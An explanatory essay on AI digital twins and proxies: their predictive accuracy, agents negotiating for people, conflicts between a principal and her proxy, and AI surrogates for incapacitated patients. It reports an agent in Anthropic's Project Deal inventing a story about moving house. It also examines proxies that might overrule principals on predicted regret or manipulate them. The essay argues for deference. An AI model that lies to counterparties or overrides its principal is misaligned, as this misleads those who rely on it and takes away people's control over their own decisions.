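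Kinzinger and Hartmann present their result as good news for companies that already hold years of customer data, since those companies might be able to build twins without a special interview. However, a shop's loyalty scheme collects far less information about each customer than a survey panel whose members answer hundreds of questions a year.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used psychological tests to study twins from the Toubia dataset. They ran the twins on several DeepSeek models, up to V4-Flash, and on Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 Max and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy across 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations between the twins' answers and the real people's answers were mostly below 0.30 when measured across people on a single question, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random answers could produce. Correlations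 across questions for a single person were much higher.

That last measure can make a twin seem more accurate than it is. Nearly everyone rates being healthy above being in debt, so a twin that captures only this preference will produce a profile that resembles almost anybody's. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team calculated its correlations this way, person by person, which is one reason they look so much better than Columbia's.

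Zhang and Ma also looked for 16 effects, mostly familiar biases, that researchers had tested in the human sample. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model, and V4-Flash reproduced the most. One task asks whether people would accept a vaccine, to test their reluctance to risk harm by acting. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse. With five of the models, the twins' refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%, so a family that consulted such a twin about a cautious patient would far too often be told that the patient would accept.

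Many commercial twins rely instead on what the people they copy have written or said in public. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, it produced fairly consistent answers, so its main difficulty was probably inferring personality from the posts.

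That study used GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, some of which are now several generations old, and a newer model might learn more from the same posts. The study did not test whether a bot like Allaire's can repeat his opinions on a subject he has often discussed. Still, its results are evidence against assuming that a large archive of someone's writing is enough to capture their character.

### Agents that bargain for people

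Surveys don't test how well a digital twin acts on someone's behalf. A twin filling in a questionnaire never has to decide when to walk away from a deal, and it can't invent a story about the person it represents if it can only answer with numbers from 1 to 7.

An agent in Project Deal, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic described such details as confabulated and suspected that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. No harm came of it, but a seller who hears such a story from someone's agent has reason to believe it.

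The employees never traded for themselves in any run, so the experiment wasn't designed to measure fidelity. The closest substitute is how the employees ranked the sets of purchases and sales their agents made in different runs. Twenty-eight employees had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in the other. Seventeen preferred the stronger model's results and eleven the weaker model's, a split that could easily arise by chance. The stronger model got better prices, but the rankings give little evidence that it was better at choosing what the employee it represented wanted.

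In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra compared negotiations by AI agents with negotiations between humans in the same marketplace. Participants wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Although the agents ran on the same model, their outcomes varied at least as much as those between humans, and differed depending on who had written the instructions. The economists call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own aims "machine fluency", and found that it varied considerably from person to person, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

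This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. But Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, and Claude had gathered everyone's instructions through the same kind of interview. Imas, Lee and Misra's participants wrote their own, so the quality could vary more. Their result also shows that an agent can reflect its principal without being faithful to them. If Ines writes vague instructions, her agent's deals will differ from other people's because of what she wrote, but they may be deals she would have refused.

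A direct test of fidelity would compare what a person would have done at each step with what their agent did. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) already provides a suitable setting. Participants played live three-person bargaining games, using an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate, and each tried all three in random order. If they also wrote down their own offer before the delegate made its move, researchers could measure the gap between the two in a negotiation rather than a survey.

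### One person and a group

Twins have done best at reproducing group results. In the Stanford study, the same four of five published experiments replicated with the twins as with the participants, and effect sizes were closely correlated across the five. But Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce average effects while giving little information about which individuals differ from the average. They point out that randomly shuffling a set of predictions among the people would leave the group result unchanged.

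Suppose 1,000 nurses receive the same job offer as Ines, and 600 of them would accept. Their twins also produce 600 acceptances, but these are spread at random across the nurses. The twins predict the group's acceptance rate perfectly, yet each has only a 52% chance of matching its own nurse (0.6 × 0.6 for matching acceptances, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for matching refusals). Predicting that every nurse would accept would be right for 60% of them, even though it would overestimate the group's acceptance rate.

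Real twins do contain some information about individuals, so they should do better than this. But a hospital could find twins useful for planning its recruitment even if no nurse should trust her own twin to accept an offer for her. A vendor's average accuracy wouldn't reassure Ines much either, because accuracy varies between people and she can't tell from the average how well her own twin predicts her.

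Ines would have to test her twin on her own decisions and compare it with a simple rule, such as taking the best-paid offer within ten miles. Even then, if the twin matched her on 40 decisions out of 50, its true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. This test is practical for routine email replies, which she writes every day. But hardly anyone has decided on 50 job offers, so she would probably lack this evidence for the choices where she most wants it.

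## Who prevails when person and proxy disagree

A proxy that matched Ines on all those decisions could still disagree with her about the next one. If she is awake and has made up her mind, but the proxy's model of her predicts a different choice, more testing won't settle whose view the next message should express.

Suppose Gwen is selling a house she inherited. In March she tells her proxy to refuse any offer under $400,000. By June she is paying for two homes, and a buyer offers $380,000 and gives her until six that evening to accept. Gwen tells the proxy to take it. The proxy has years of her messages and the recent sale prices on the street, and it predicts she will regret the sale by August. Gwen is an adult of sound mind, and the proxy has no interests of its own.

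The decision could belong to Gwen as she is in June, Gwen as she was in March, a hypothetical Gwen who knows more than either, or someone else.

### Withdrawing an instruction

The simplest rule is that Gwen's present decision prevails. The proxy could turn down offers in March only because she had told it to, and nothing else gives it a say over her house. Similarly, under common law, a principal can generally dismiss a human agent at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract and she owes the agent money. The rule also fits Sweeney's picture of the ideal proxy as a conduit, since a conduit makes no decisions of its own that could conflict with hers.

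Withdrawal can be partial. Bonagiri and colleagues want people to be able to pause a twin or narrow its powers as well as switch it off. Gwen could lower the floor to $380,000 for this one buyer and leave the rest of her instructions unchanged.

Her decision is still hers if she makes it under pressure. The cost of two homes is part of her situation and a good reason to accept less. But if the buyer had threatened her, or a fraudster had sent the message in a copy of her voice, the proxy would have no free decision of hers to obey. The proxy may therefore check that the message is genuine and that she means to drop the floor, though checking five times as the deadline approaches would obstruct her.

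Withdrawal often comes too late. Suppose the proxy turned down $390,000 on Monday, as instructed, and that buyer has since bought another house. Nothing Gwen decides on Tuesday will bring him back. This limits what her decision can achieve, but she still decides what the proxy does next.

A more serious problem is that other people rely on the proxy's decisions. Suppose the proxy accepts the $380,000 at five o'clock, the buyer gives notice on his flat, and at eight Gwen wants to pull out. She can order the proxy to stop sending documents, but she can't command the buyer, and Bonagiri and colleagues accordingly make the power to revoke subject to third parties' rights. If she had secretly withdrawn the proxy's authority before it signed, whether the buyer could hold her to the deal would depend on the law of apparent authority. The rule that her present decision prevails applies between Gwen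 and her proxy, so it doesn't entitle her to change a deal with someone else.

Some decisions also happen too fast to veto. If the buyer has a proxy too, the two programs might exchange thirty offers in ten seconds. Gwen couldn't step in in time, so only what she decided beforehand could control the outcome. This is easy to fix for a house sale by letting the proxies negotiate at any speed but requiring Gwen to confirm the final acceptance. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend such confirmation thresholds for high-stakes actions. In a market where an hour's delay loses the deal, she would have to rely on limits she had set in advance, and withdrawing the proxy's authority would affect only the next trade.

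### Binding a later self

Perhaps Gwen gave the March instruction because she knows she gives in when buyers push. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he tells the sailors to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. People call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. If Gwen made one, her earlier decision might prevail over her present one.

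The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), defined binding oneself as making one decision now in order to make another more likely later. He required the first decision to start a process in the outside world, so merely resolving to be firm doesn't count. To meet this test, Gwen would have to set her proxy to ignore her if she later asks it to drop the floor.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a Denver clinic that offered cocaine users a harsh version of this. A patient could write a letter confessing to the addiction, address it to the person they least wanted to read it, and leave it with the clinic. A doctor, for instance, might address his to the board that licensed him. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter.

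The best argument for enforcing such commitments is that people value being able to make them. If the latest decision always wins, Gwen can't stop herself from abandoning a plan on a bad afternoon, and a proxy that claims to respect her choices has ignored her choice to bind herself. Self-binding can also help her bargain, as Schelling pointed out in his work on conflict. Buyers have no reason to press Gwen for a price below $400,000 if they know she can't accept one, but they will press her if they know she can release her proxy with a text message.

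The main argument against letting the earlier self prevail is that the later self may know something the earlier one didn't. Another of Schelling's examples is a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she begs for it. When she begs, she may only be giving in to the pain, but she now knows how bad it is, which she could only guess before. Gwen was calmer in March, but she didn't know what three months of paying for two homes would be like, so her calm doesn't show that she was better placed to decide.

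So a proxy should hold Gwen to an earlier commitment only under fairly strict conditions:

1. She said expressly that the instruction should survive her own later objection.
2. She was competent and reasonably well informed when she said it, and nobody who stood to gain had pushed her into it.
3. She described the state of mind she was guarding against, and it is the one she is in now.
4. The commitment ends on a set date, and she can afford the worst it is likely to cost her.
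5. She left a way out that doesn't depend on the mood she distrusted.

The last condition raises the question of who may release her. If Gwen can release herself on the spot, the commitment achieves nothing. The recipient of an ordinary promise can release the person who made it, but here the recipient is the Gwen of March, whom nobody can consult. Gwen could release herself after a delay, such as two days, or she could name someone in March, such as her sister, to hear her reasons in June and decide. She could also list facts that would end the commitment automatically, such as losing her job. Ulysses's sailors were right to ignore his pleas, but they should have untied him if the ship had caught fire. The proxy's vendor is a bad choice to decide on Gwen's release, because it may earn a fee that depends on whether she sells.

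Common law gives limited help to people who want to bind themselves through an agent. A person can generally revoke an agent's power, even if the document calls it irrevocable, unless the power secures someone else's interest, as when a borrower gives a lender the power to sell the collateral. Gwen could generally revoke a power that protects her only from herself, because it secures nobody else's interest.

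Gwen's instruction fails the first condition. "Refuse anything under $400,000" covers how the proxy should treat buyers, but not what it should do if she changes her mind, so her present decision should prevail. If she had added "even if I tell you to take less, until I've slept on it twice", the proxy should make her wait. Because the offer would lapse at six, waiting would amount to refusing it. She would have good reason to be annoyed, but anyone who sets up a delay should expect it to work against them sometimes.

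### The better-informed self

The proxy's warning amounts to a claim that Gwen would refuse the offer if she saw her situation clearly, and is not based on either instruction. A family of philosophical theories about well-being is built on the same idea. Loeb (1995) traced their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must be linked to what motivates her and that her motives are better when she knows the facts.

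Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes how these theories develop. The simplest view is that something is good for a person if and only if she desires it. This fails because she may desire a drug without knowing what it will do to her. The next version counts only what she would desire if she had the relevant information. But information is useless to someone who can't understand it, and she could know all about two films without knowing how they would affect her. So the theory has to count what she would desire if she also had greater powers of understanding, experience of all the lives open to her, and the ability to reason properly from ends to means.

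An idealised self can be so changed that she is hardly the same person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose idealised self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire for a hard problem is very weak evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well. Peter Railton's solution, in 1986, was to treat the idealised self as an adviser. On his account, something is good for Gwen if a fully informed and rational Gwen, thinking about the actual Gwen's situation, would want the actual Gwen to want it. The adviser may not need money herself, but she can take into account that Gwen does.

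Gwen's proxy is a modest adviser by this standard, since it has only some house prices and a lot of old messages to go on. Critics of these theories doubt that even the ideal adviser makes sense. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) attacked the idea of a "birds-eye point of view" from which people could compare all their possible lives. As Shemmer summarises their shared objection, the adviser must know how each life would feel to the person living it, but seeing an event from one point of view can rule out seeing it from a conflicting one.

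Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference. Rosati also objects that people may not care what their adviser wants. A woman who bluntly points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy her adviser would need to understand the friends' discomfort, so she may not care about the adviser's wishes.

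Norlin wasn't convinced that Rosati had shown the adviser to be impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments apply only to full information, or everything there is to know about the options. A theory based on what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing might avoid them. Rosati also argues that people have ideals about who to be which conflict with their present motives. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis by Beaulieu, defends the full-information theory against this point by counting those ideals among the motives.

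The modest version is enough for selling a house, because a Gwen who has seen the prices on her street and had a night's sleep is recognisably Gwen. The objections are much stronger for choices that would change her, such as whether to have children, because the Gwen who would advise from experience is partly a product of the choice. But even with a house, the proxy can idealise away too much. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories remove help to shape our capacity to value things. An adviser who imagines Gwen without money worries may fail to see why she would give up $20,000 for certainty.

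### Good advice and the right to impose it

Even if the theory and the proxy are both right, and refusing $380,000 would be better for Gwen, it doesn't follow that the proxy may refuse it. Gwen's doctor may know that she would be better off without alcohol, but he isn't entitled to throw out her drinks. A theory of well-being describes what would be good for someone, not whether anyone else may bring it about against her wishes. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists are justified in relying on some versions of these theories, and an economist can do that without gaining any power over the people whose welfare she measures.

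Shemmer builds part of this distinction into the theory itself. He imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self now thinks it would be good for the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no reason to. So Shemmer requires the informed self to give only advice that the person could in principle reasonably accept. She needn't follow the reasoning herself, as long as someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification. Advice that fails this test, he says, "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition".

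This is a useful test for a proxy's warnings. Gwen can assess the claim that "two similar houses sold last month for $405,000 and $410,000," but not the claim that "the model predicts regret." A warning that passes the test is worth hearing, but she can reasonably accept or reject the advice.

Predicted regret is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that if Gwen refuses, she has a 70% chance of getting $400,000 within two months and a 30% chance of having to settle for $360,000, and that the wait costs her $6,000 either way. On average, refusing then gets her:

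0.7 × $394,000 + 0.3 × $354,000 = $382,000

The proxy may be right that Gwen will probably regret accepting, because there is a 70% chance that a better offer is coming. But refusing is worth only $2,000 more on average, and it has a 30% chance of leaving her $26,000 worse off. Many sensible people would take the $380,000. If Gwen refused and ended up with $360,000, she would regret that too, so an honest proxy would warn her about both regrets.

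Some of Gwen's regret might come from the March instruction. A commenter on the online essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that people typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains of the same size, and that what counts as a loss depends on where they start. To Gwen, $380,000 feels like losing $20,000 because she had settled on $400,000. If she had told the proxy in March to refuse anything under $370,000, the same $380,000 would feel like a gain.

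### Extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had matured together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

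He describes three ways in which working out a volition can go wrong, and all of them could affect Gwen's proxy. Spread is unpredictability, which arises here because nobody knows whether a better buyer will appear. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Gwen would be sorry whichever way she chose. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the actual person. Fred's distance is very short, because he would ask for box B the moment he learned where the diamond was. If Gwen hears about the two recent sales and says "Then let's wait", hers is short too, and she and her proxy no longer disagree. The proxy would need authority over her only if she heard the argument and still wanted to sell.

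Yudkowsky advises a human friend to give way in that situation. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and have an evolved tendency to meddle. A sufficiently accurate proxy might have neither fault. He also thinks a genie shouldn't follow the friend's rule. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie warning him about a fatal wish, then granting it anyway.

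A house-selling proxy is closer to the friend than to the genie, mainly because Gwen stands to lose money rather than her life. There is also a reason to defer to her however much the software improves: she owns the house, she will live with the result, and she never agreed that the proxy could overrule her. Yudkowsky's reasons for deference concern only how often the adviser would be wrong.

Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that extrapolated wishes should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. A distant future self could veto something that people would predictably regret, but would need to meet a much higher standard before ordering anything specific. He had second thoughts about building this rule into the AI from the start. Under the same rule, a proxy could block a sale because it predicted regret, but could never force one for that reason. Blocking can also do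 harm, since Gwen loses the buyer if her proxy blocks the sale until morning.

Giving a model the power to block its principal could also make its mistakes hard to detect. Bonagiri and colleagues describe an "epistemic authority shift", in which people begin to trust a model of someone over that person's own account. The therapist of Diego, their hypothetical patient, might come to treat his disagreement as a symptom the model had predicted, when it was really a reason to revise the model. Similarly, a proxy could attribute everything Gwen says in favour of selling to the pressure she is under, and then nothing she says would count as evidence that the proxy is wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues propose that people should be able to object that a model doesn't represent them without having to prove, in technical terms, that it is false.

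They also worry that such a model may identify which arguments a person accepts when tired and which fears motivate her most. A proxy that can predict Gwen's regret could talk her out of almost anything. It should explain its reasons to her once, plainly, and then do as she says.

### Predicting a choice and making it

Perfect predictions wouldn't change this. In the dispute over the $380,000, Gwen has already chosen, and the proxy opposes her choice because it predicts how she will feel in August, or what she would choose with better information. The commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives a starker example. An accurate model of someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water will predict that he drinks it. To learn that he would rather have water, the AI has to replace his beliefs with its own and run the model again. Software can be excellent at predicting what a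 person will do and poor at predicting what he would choose if he were better informed.

Suppose the person and the proxy agree. At 5:00 Gwen is still deciding, but her proxy can infallibly predict that she will accept at 5:55. May it accept for her now, even though she hasn't authorised it to?

A proxy's prediction that Gwen will accept an offer may not count as her acceptance, because only accepting commits her to the sale. A registrar must still ask for the bride's consent, even when certain she will give it, and a neighbour who correctly predicted when Gwen would sell wouldn't have sold anything. Even if Gwen is going to accept, she has promised the buyer nothing and is free to walk away until she does.

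Some choices also don't exist until the person makes them. Yudkowsky thinks people may only be able to answer his hardest questions by working through them and deciding. If so, they can't ask their volitions for the answer. Gwen may not have a settled view about the offer until she has finished thinking. The proxy is then predicting what her thinking will produce, and she has to do that thinking for the decision to be hers.

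A perfect model would also predict how people would feel about its use. Yudkowsky imagines his AI learning to predict people and then predicting that they wouldn't want a mere machine to predict them. In that case, he wants the project to fail harmlessly. A perfect model of Gwen might well predict that she will accept, and also that she would be furious to find the proxy had already accepted for her.

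The best reply is that this gives too much weight to the act of choosing. If Gwen gets the same price from the same buyer either way, and the proxy saves her an hour of worry, it is hard to say what she has lost. People give up choices like this all the time. Nobody thinks a regular customer loses control of her lunch when she orders "the usual" and relies on the waiter to know what she wants.

Choosing often has little value, as this argument says, but the customer did order. The waiter used what he knew to decide what to bring, and it was her order because she asked for it. If he had brought the same sandwich to her office unasked and charged her for it, she could have refused to pay, even if she had been about to ring him. Gwen could similarly tell her proxy to accept whenever it is sure that she would, which might be sensible if it really were infallible. Better predictions give people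 more reason to authorise a proxy, but the proxy still needs their authorisation.

The case is harder if the proxy foresees, again infallibly, that Gwen will agree to sell tonight and want to withdraw tomorrow morning, because obeying her then seems perverse. But the proxy can tell her what it foresees, and for most people this would be an overwhelming reason to wait. If she still wants to sell, perhaps because she expects tomorrow's doubts to pass too, the proxy has no better claim to act for tomorrow's Gwen than she does.

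### Letting someone else decide

A third party could settle the dispute instead, but whether it should depends largely on the question. Whether Gwen really sent the message accepting $380,000 is a question of fact, and an outsider may be better able to answer it than a proxy that a fraudster might have fooled. An outsider can also help interpret the March instruction, including whether she meant it to stand even if she later changed her mind. But whether to sell is her decision, unless she has given someone else a say.

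Suppose Gwen arranged in March that her sister must approve any sale under $400,000. The sister's power comes from Gwen, so the earlier rules still apply. If Gwen can cancel the arrangement whenever she likes, her present decision prevails. If she deliberately made it hard to cancel, she has bound herself, and her sister enforces that commitment. A third party has an independent say only if their power doesn't come from Gwen. If the aunt left the house to Gwen and her brother jointly, for example, he can refuse to sell because he owns half of it, regardless of how well he understands Gwen.

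Yudkowsky says he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. Anyone who offers to speak for the real Gwen should face the same suspicion. The vendor is an especially doubtful judge, because it may profit from completed deals or fear complaints about bad ones. Bonagiri and colleagues call for independent review of high-stakes proxy actions, scaled to the risk, and a procedure for people to dispute what a proxy has done.

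Such a review works better for disputes about past actions and standing permissions than for an offer that expires at six. In Yudkowsky's design, if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer instead of guessing. That is sensible when the decision can wait. But a reviewer who takes two days over Gwen's sale has in effect decided against it, so the rules need to specify what happens in the meantime. While a competent principal is present and the message is clearly hers, the default should be to do what she asks.

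### Two proxies for one person

This default doesn't help when Gwen has two proxies and can't be reached. Suppose she is on a plane when the $380,000 offer arrives. Her property proxy has the March instruction to refuse anything under $400,000. In May she told a finance proxy to raise $50,000 in cash by the end of June and sell whatever it needed to. The property proxy moves to reject the offer, and the finance proxy moves to accept it.

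Scope is the first thing to check, because it may remove the conflict. If Gwen gave the finance proxy access only to her investments, it has no authority over the house, however recent its instructions are. Bonagiri and colleagues want permissions tied to particular purposes. One advantage is that fewer proxies would have overlapping powers.

If both proxies do have power over the house, the finance proxy has the more recent instruction and the property proxy has the more specific one. When statutes conflict, lawyers have one maxim that the later law prevails and another that the more specific law does, and they commonly let an earlier specific rule survive a later general one. This seems right for Gwen too. When she told the finance proxy to sell whatever it needed to, she was probably thinking of shares, whereas in March she was certainly thinking of the house. But the more specific instruction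 shouldn't always prevail. If her message in May had been "Ignore everything I said before and get me the cash", it would have cancelled the floor despite being general, because she would plainly have meant it to.

Recency is also easy to misapply, because a new proxy may be running on old instructions. The date that matters is when Gwen gave the instruction. If she buys a proxy in June and imports her settings from three years ago, the newer proxy has the older instructions. A proxy's own actions shouldn't count as new instructions either. Otherwise the finance proxy could accept the offer, the property proxy could cancel the acceptance, and the two could keep overriding each other.

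If the proxies are only making predictions, each one's record of accuracy about Gwen is the better guide. Peng and colleagues found that a newer model isn't automatically more accurate, but newer information about her does matter. A twin that stopped learning about her before she had to pay for two homes lacks the main reason she might sell. Bonagiri and colleagues would let her retire an outdated model, which would also end its disagreements with her current one.

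Conflicts between work and private life are harder because both proxies may be acting within their scope. Suppose Maya's work twin accepts a client meeting for six on Thursday, but her private proxy has promised her daughter that she will attend a school concert at the same time. Favoring the more specific instruction helps if she told the private proxy to keep that evening free and gave the work twin only a general instruction to accept client meetings before seven. It doesn't help if both instructions were specific.

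A first-come rule would favour whichever proxy replies faster, and Maya's employer may have set up the work twin to reply instantly. The twin's prediction that she would choose the meeting is also somewhat doubtful. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such a system may infer Maya's values from emails she wrote under time pressure to people with power over her. Those emails are good evidence of how she answers her manager, but much weaker evidence of what she would choose if her manager weren't waiting for a reply.

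Neither proxy should be able to overrule the other, and both should wait and ask Maya. If she can't answer in time, they should take whichever course is easier to undo. Here the work twin should probably give way, because the client can usually meet on Friday and the concert happens only once.

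## Proxies for people who are incapacitated or dead

Maya's two proxies can wait and ask her where she wants to be on Thursday evening. If she were in a coma, nobody could ask her, and her doctors might not be able to wait. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack decision-making capacity when a key medical decision comes up.

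Medicine had rules for making decisions on behalf of incapacitated patients long before anyone proposed using software to do it. An advance directive is a document in which a competent person says how doctors should treat them if they lose capacity, or names someone to decide. A surrogate is whoever decides for the patient, either someone the patient appointed or the next of kin designated by law. If the patient left no instructions, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate should choose what is in the patient's best interests.

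These standards can conflict. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances. A surrogate who considered only such a patient's health would accept a transfusion, while one who used substituted judgment would refuse it.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) splits substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. Predictive software can help only with the factual question.

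### How well relatives predict

Surrogates correctly predict which treatments a patient would want about 68% of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. This figure comes from a systematic review of 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published in 2006 and summarise in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The patients, who could still decide for themselves, said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various imagined situations, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers.

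The obvious ways to make surrogates more accurate don't seem to work. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have picked, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, suggests that such talks only make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Several studies found that doctors predict patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives do.

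In real cases, some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A daughter who approves a ventilator because she thinks it will do her father good hasn't mispredicted his choice, even if he would have refused it. But this can't explain why accuracy was only 68% in the review, because its studies told surrogates to predict.

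Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most people's preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. So even a perfect record of what a patient said last year would sometimes differ from what she would say now.

### Predictors built from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a simple rule that generalises about what Americans want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule uses no information about the patient except the medical facts. On the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, relatives who knew the patient,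 were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a full proposal called the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record their age, sex, religion and other characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter her details and get an estimate of what people like her prefer.

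The average accuracy of such a predictor doesn't show whom its mistakes affect. In one national survey, 75% of American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A predictor based only on this figure would predict refusal for everyone in such a coma, and would be wrong about everyone in the other 25%. Relatives make mistakes too, but someone in that minority may have a husband who knows they don't share the majority's view.

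More demographic detail would identify some of that minority, but it can also mislead. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust. A predictor trained on these orders can't distinguish a patient who wants every possible treatment from one who would sign the order if she trusted her doctor. More records may not fix this, because medical records also tend to leave out the preferences of marginalised patients.

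Philosophers have mostly objected that the predictor bases decisions on the wrong reasons. Even if 90% of retired teachers would refuse dialysis in some situation, that statistic isn't why any particular teacher would refuse it. Critics think respecting her means deciding for reasons she would recognise as her own.

### A predictor built from one patient's records

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalised version, the P4, to meet this objection. The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on one patient's emails, blog posts and medical records, and on any answers she had given about treatment while she was well. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want. The designers could give medical material more influence than, say, her shopping history by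 training the model on it more times.

In one example, S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The population predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 trained on her own writing might indicate that she would want it.

Nobody appears to have finished and tested a P4 of this kind. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues said in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they were still working on a prototype. Ars Technica reported in October 2025 that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate, although the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was taking the first steps towards a pilot.

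Researchers have tested simpler predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' own partners. This is the best evidence so far that software can predict patients' preferences about as well as relatives can. But the study covered only one decision, and even the most personalised of its three models learned from survey answers, not letters or emails. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested a language model, GPT-4, on predicting 20 treatment choices after seeing 28 others by the same patient. However, the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history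 of cancer.

The case for expecting a P4 to succeed therefore relies heavily on research outside medicine, especially the Stanford twins. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates. But the Stanford twins' 85% was relative to how consistently people gave the same answers themselves. Their raw match rate was 69%, almost the same as the surrogates' 68%. That comparison is rough, because many of the survey questions had more than two possible answers, which made them harder to guess. The Stanford result makes a P4 worth testing but doesn't show that it would outperform a spouse.

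### Marchegiani's dilemma

A more basic objection is that even an accurate P4 would be the wrong tool. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should look at that evidence directly. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer based on what people in general tend to write, and it may do so in the patient's own style.

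Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be brain damaged and completely paralysed. Suppose a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a long, serious exchange of messages that she could think of nothing worse than living like that. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but fine-tuning would have removed the date, the friend and the tone of the conversation, which make the message such good evidence. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, a P4 could predict just as confidently that she would want to live.

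Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence about a patient's wishes is the most realistic case. In one example, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its view. Recently she told one friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce that view because she expressed it more often, even though by then she was only pretending to hold it.

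Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find Alice's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. Her family and doctors would then weigh them. Marchegiani admits that verbatim messages reveal more than a prediction does. A husband searching for his wife's views on ventilators might find out about her affair. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could look through the results first.

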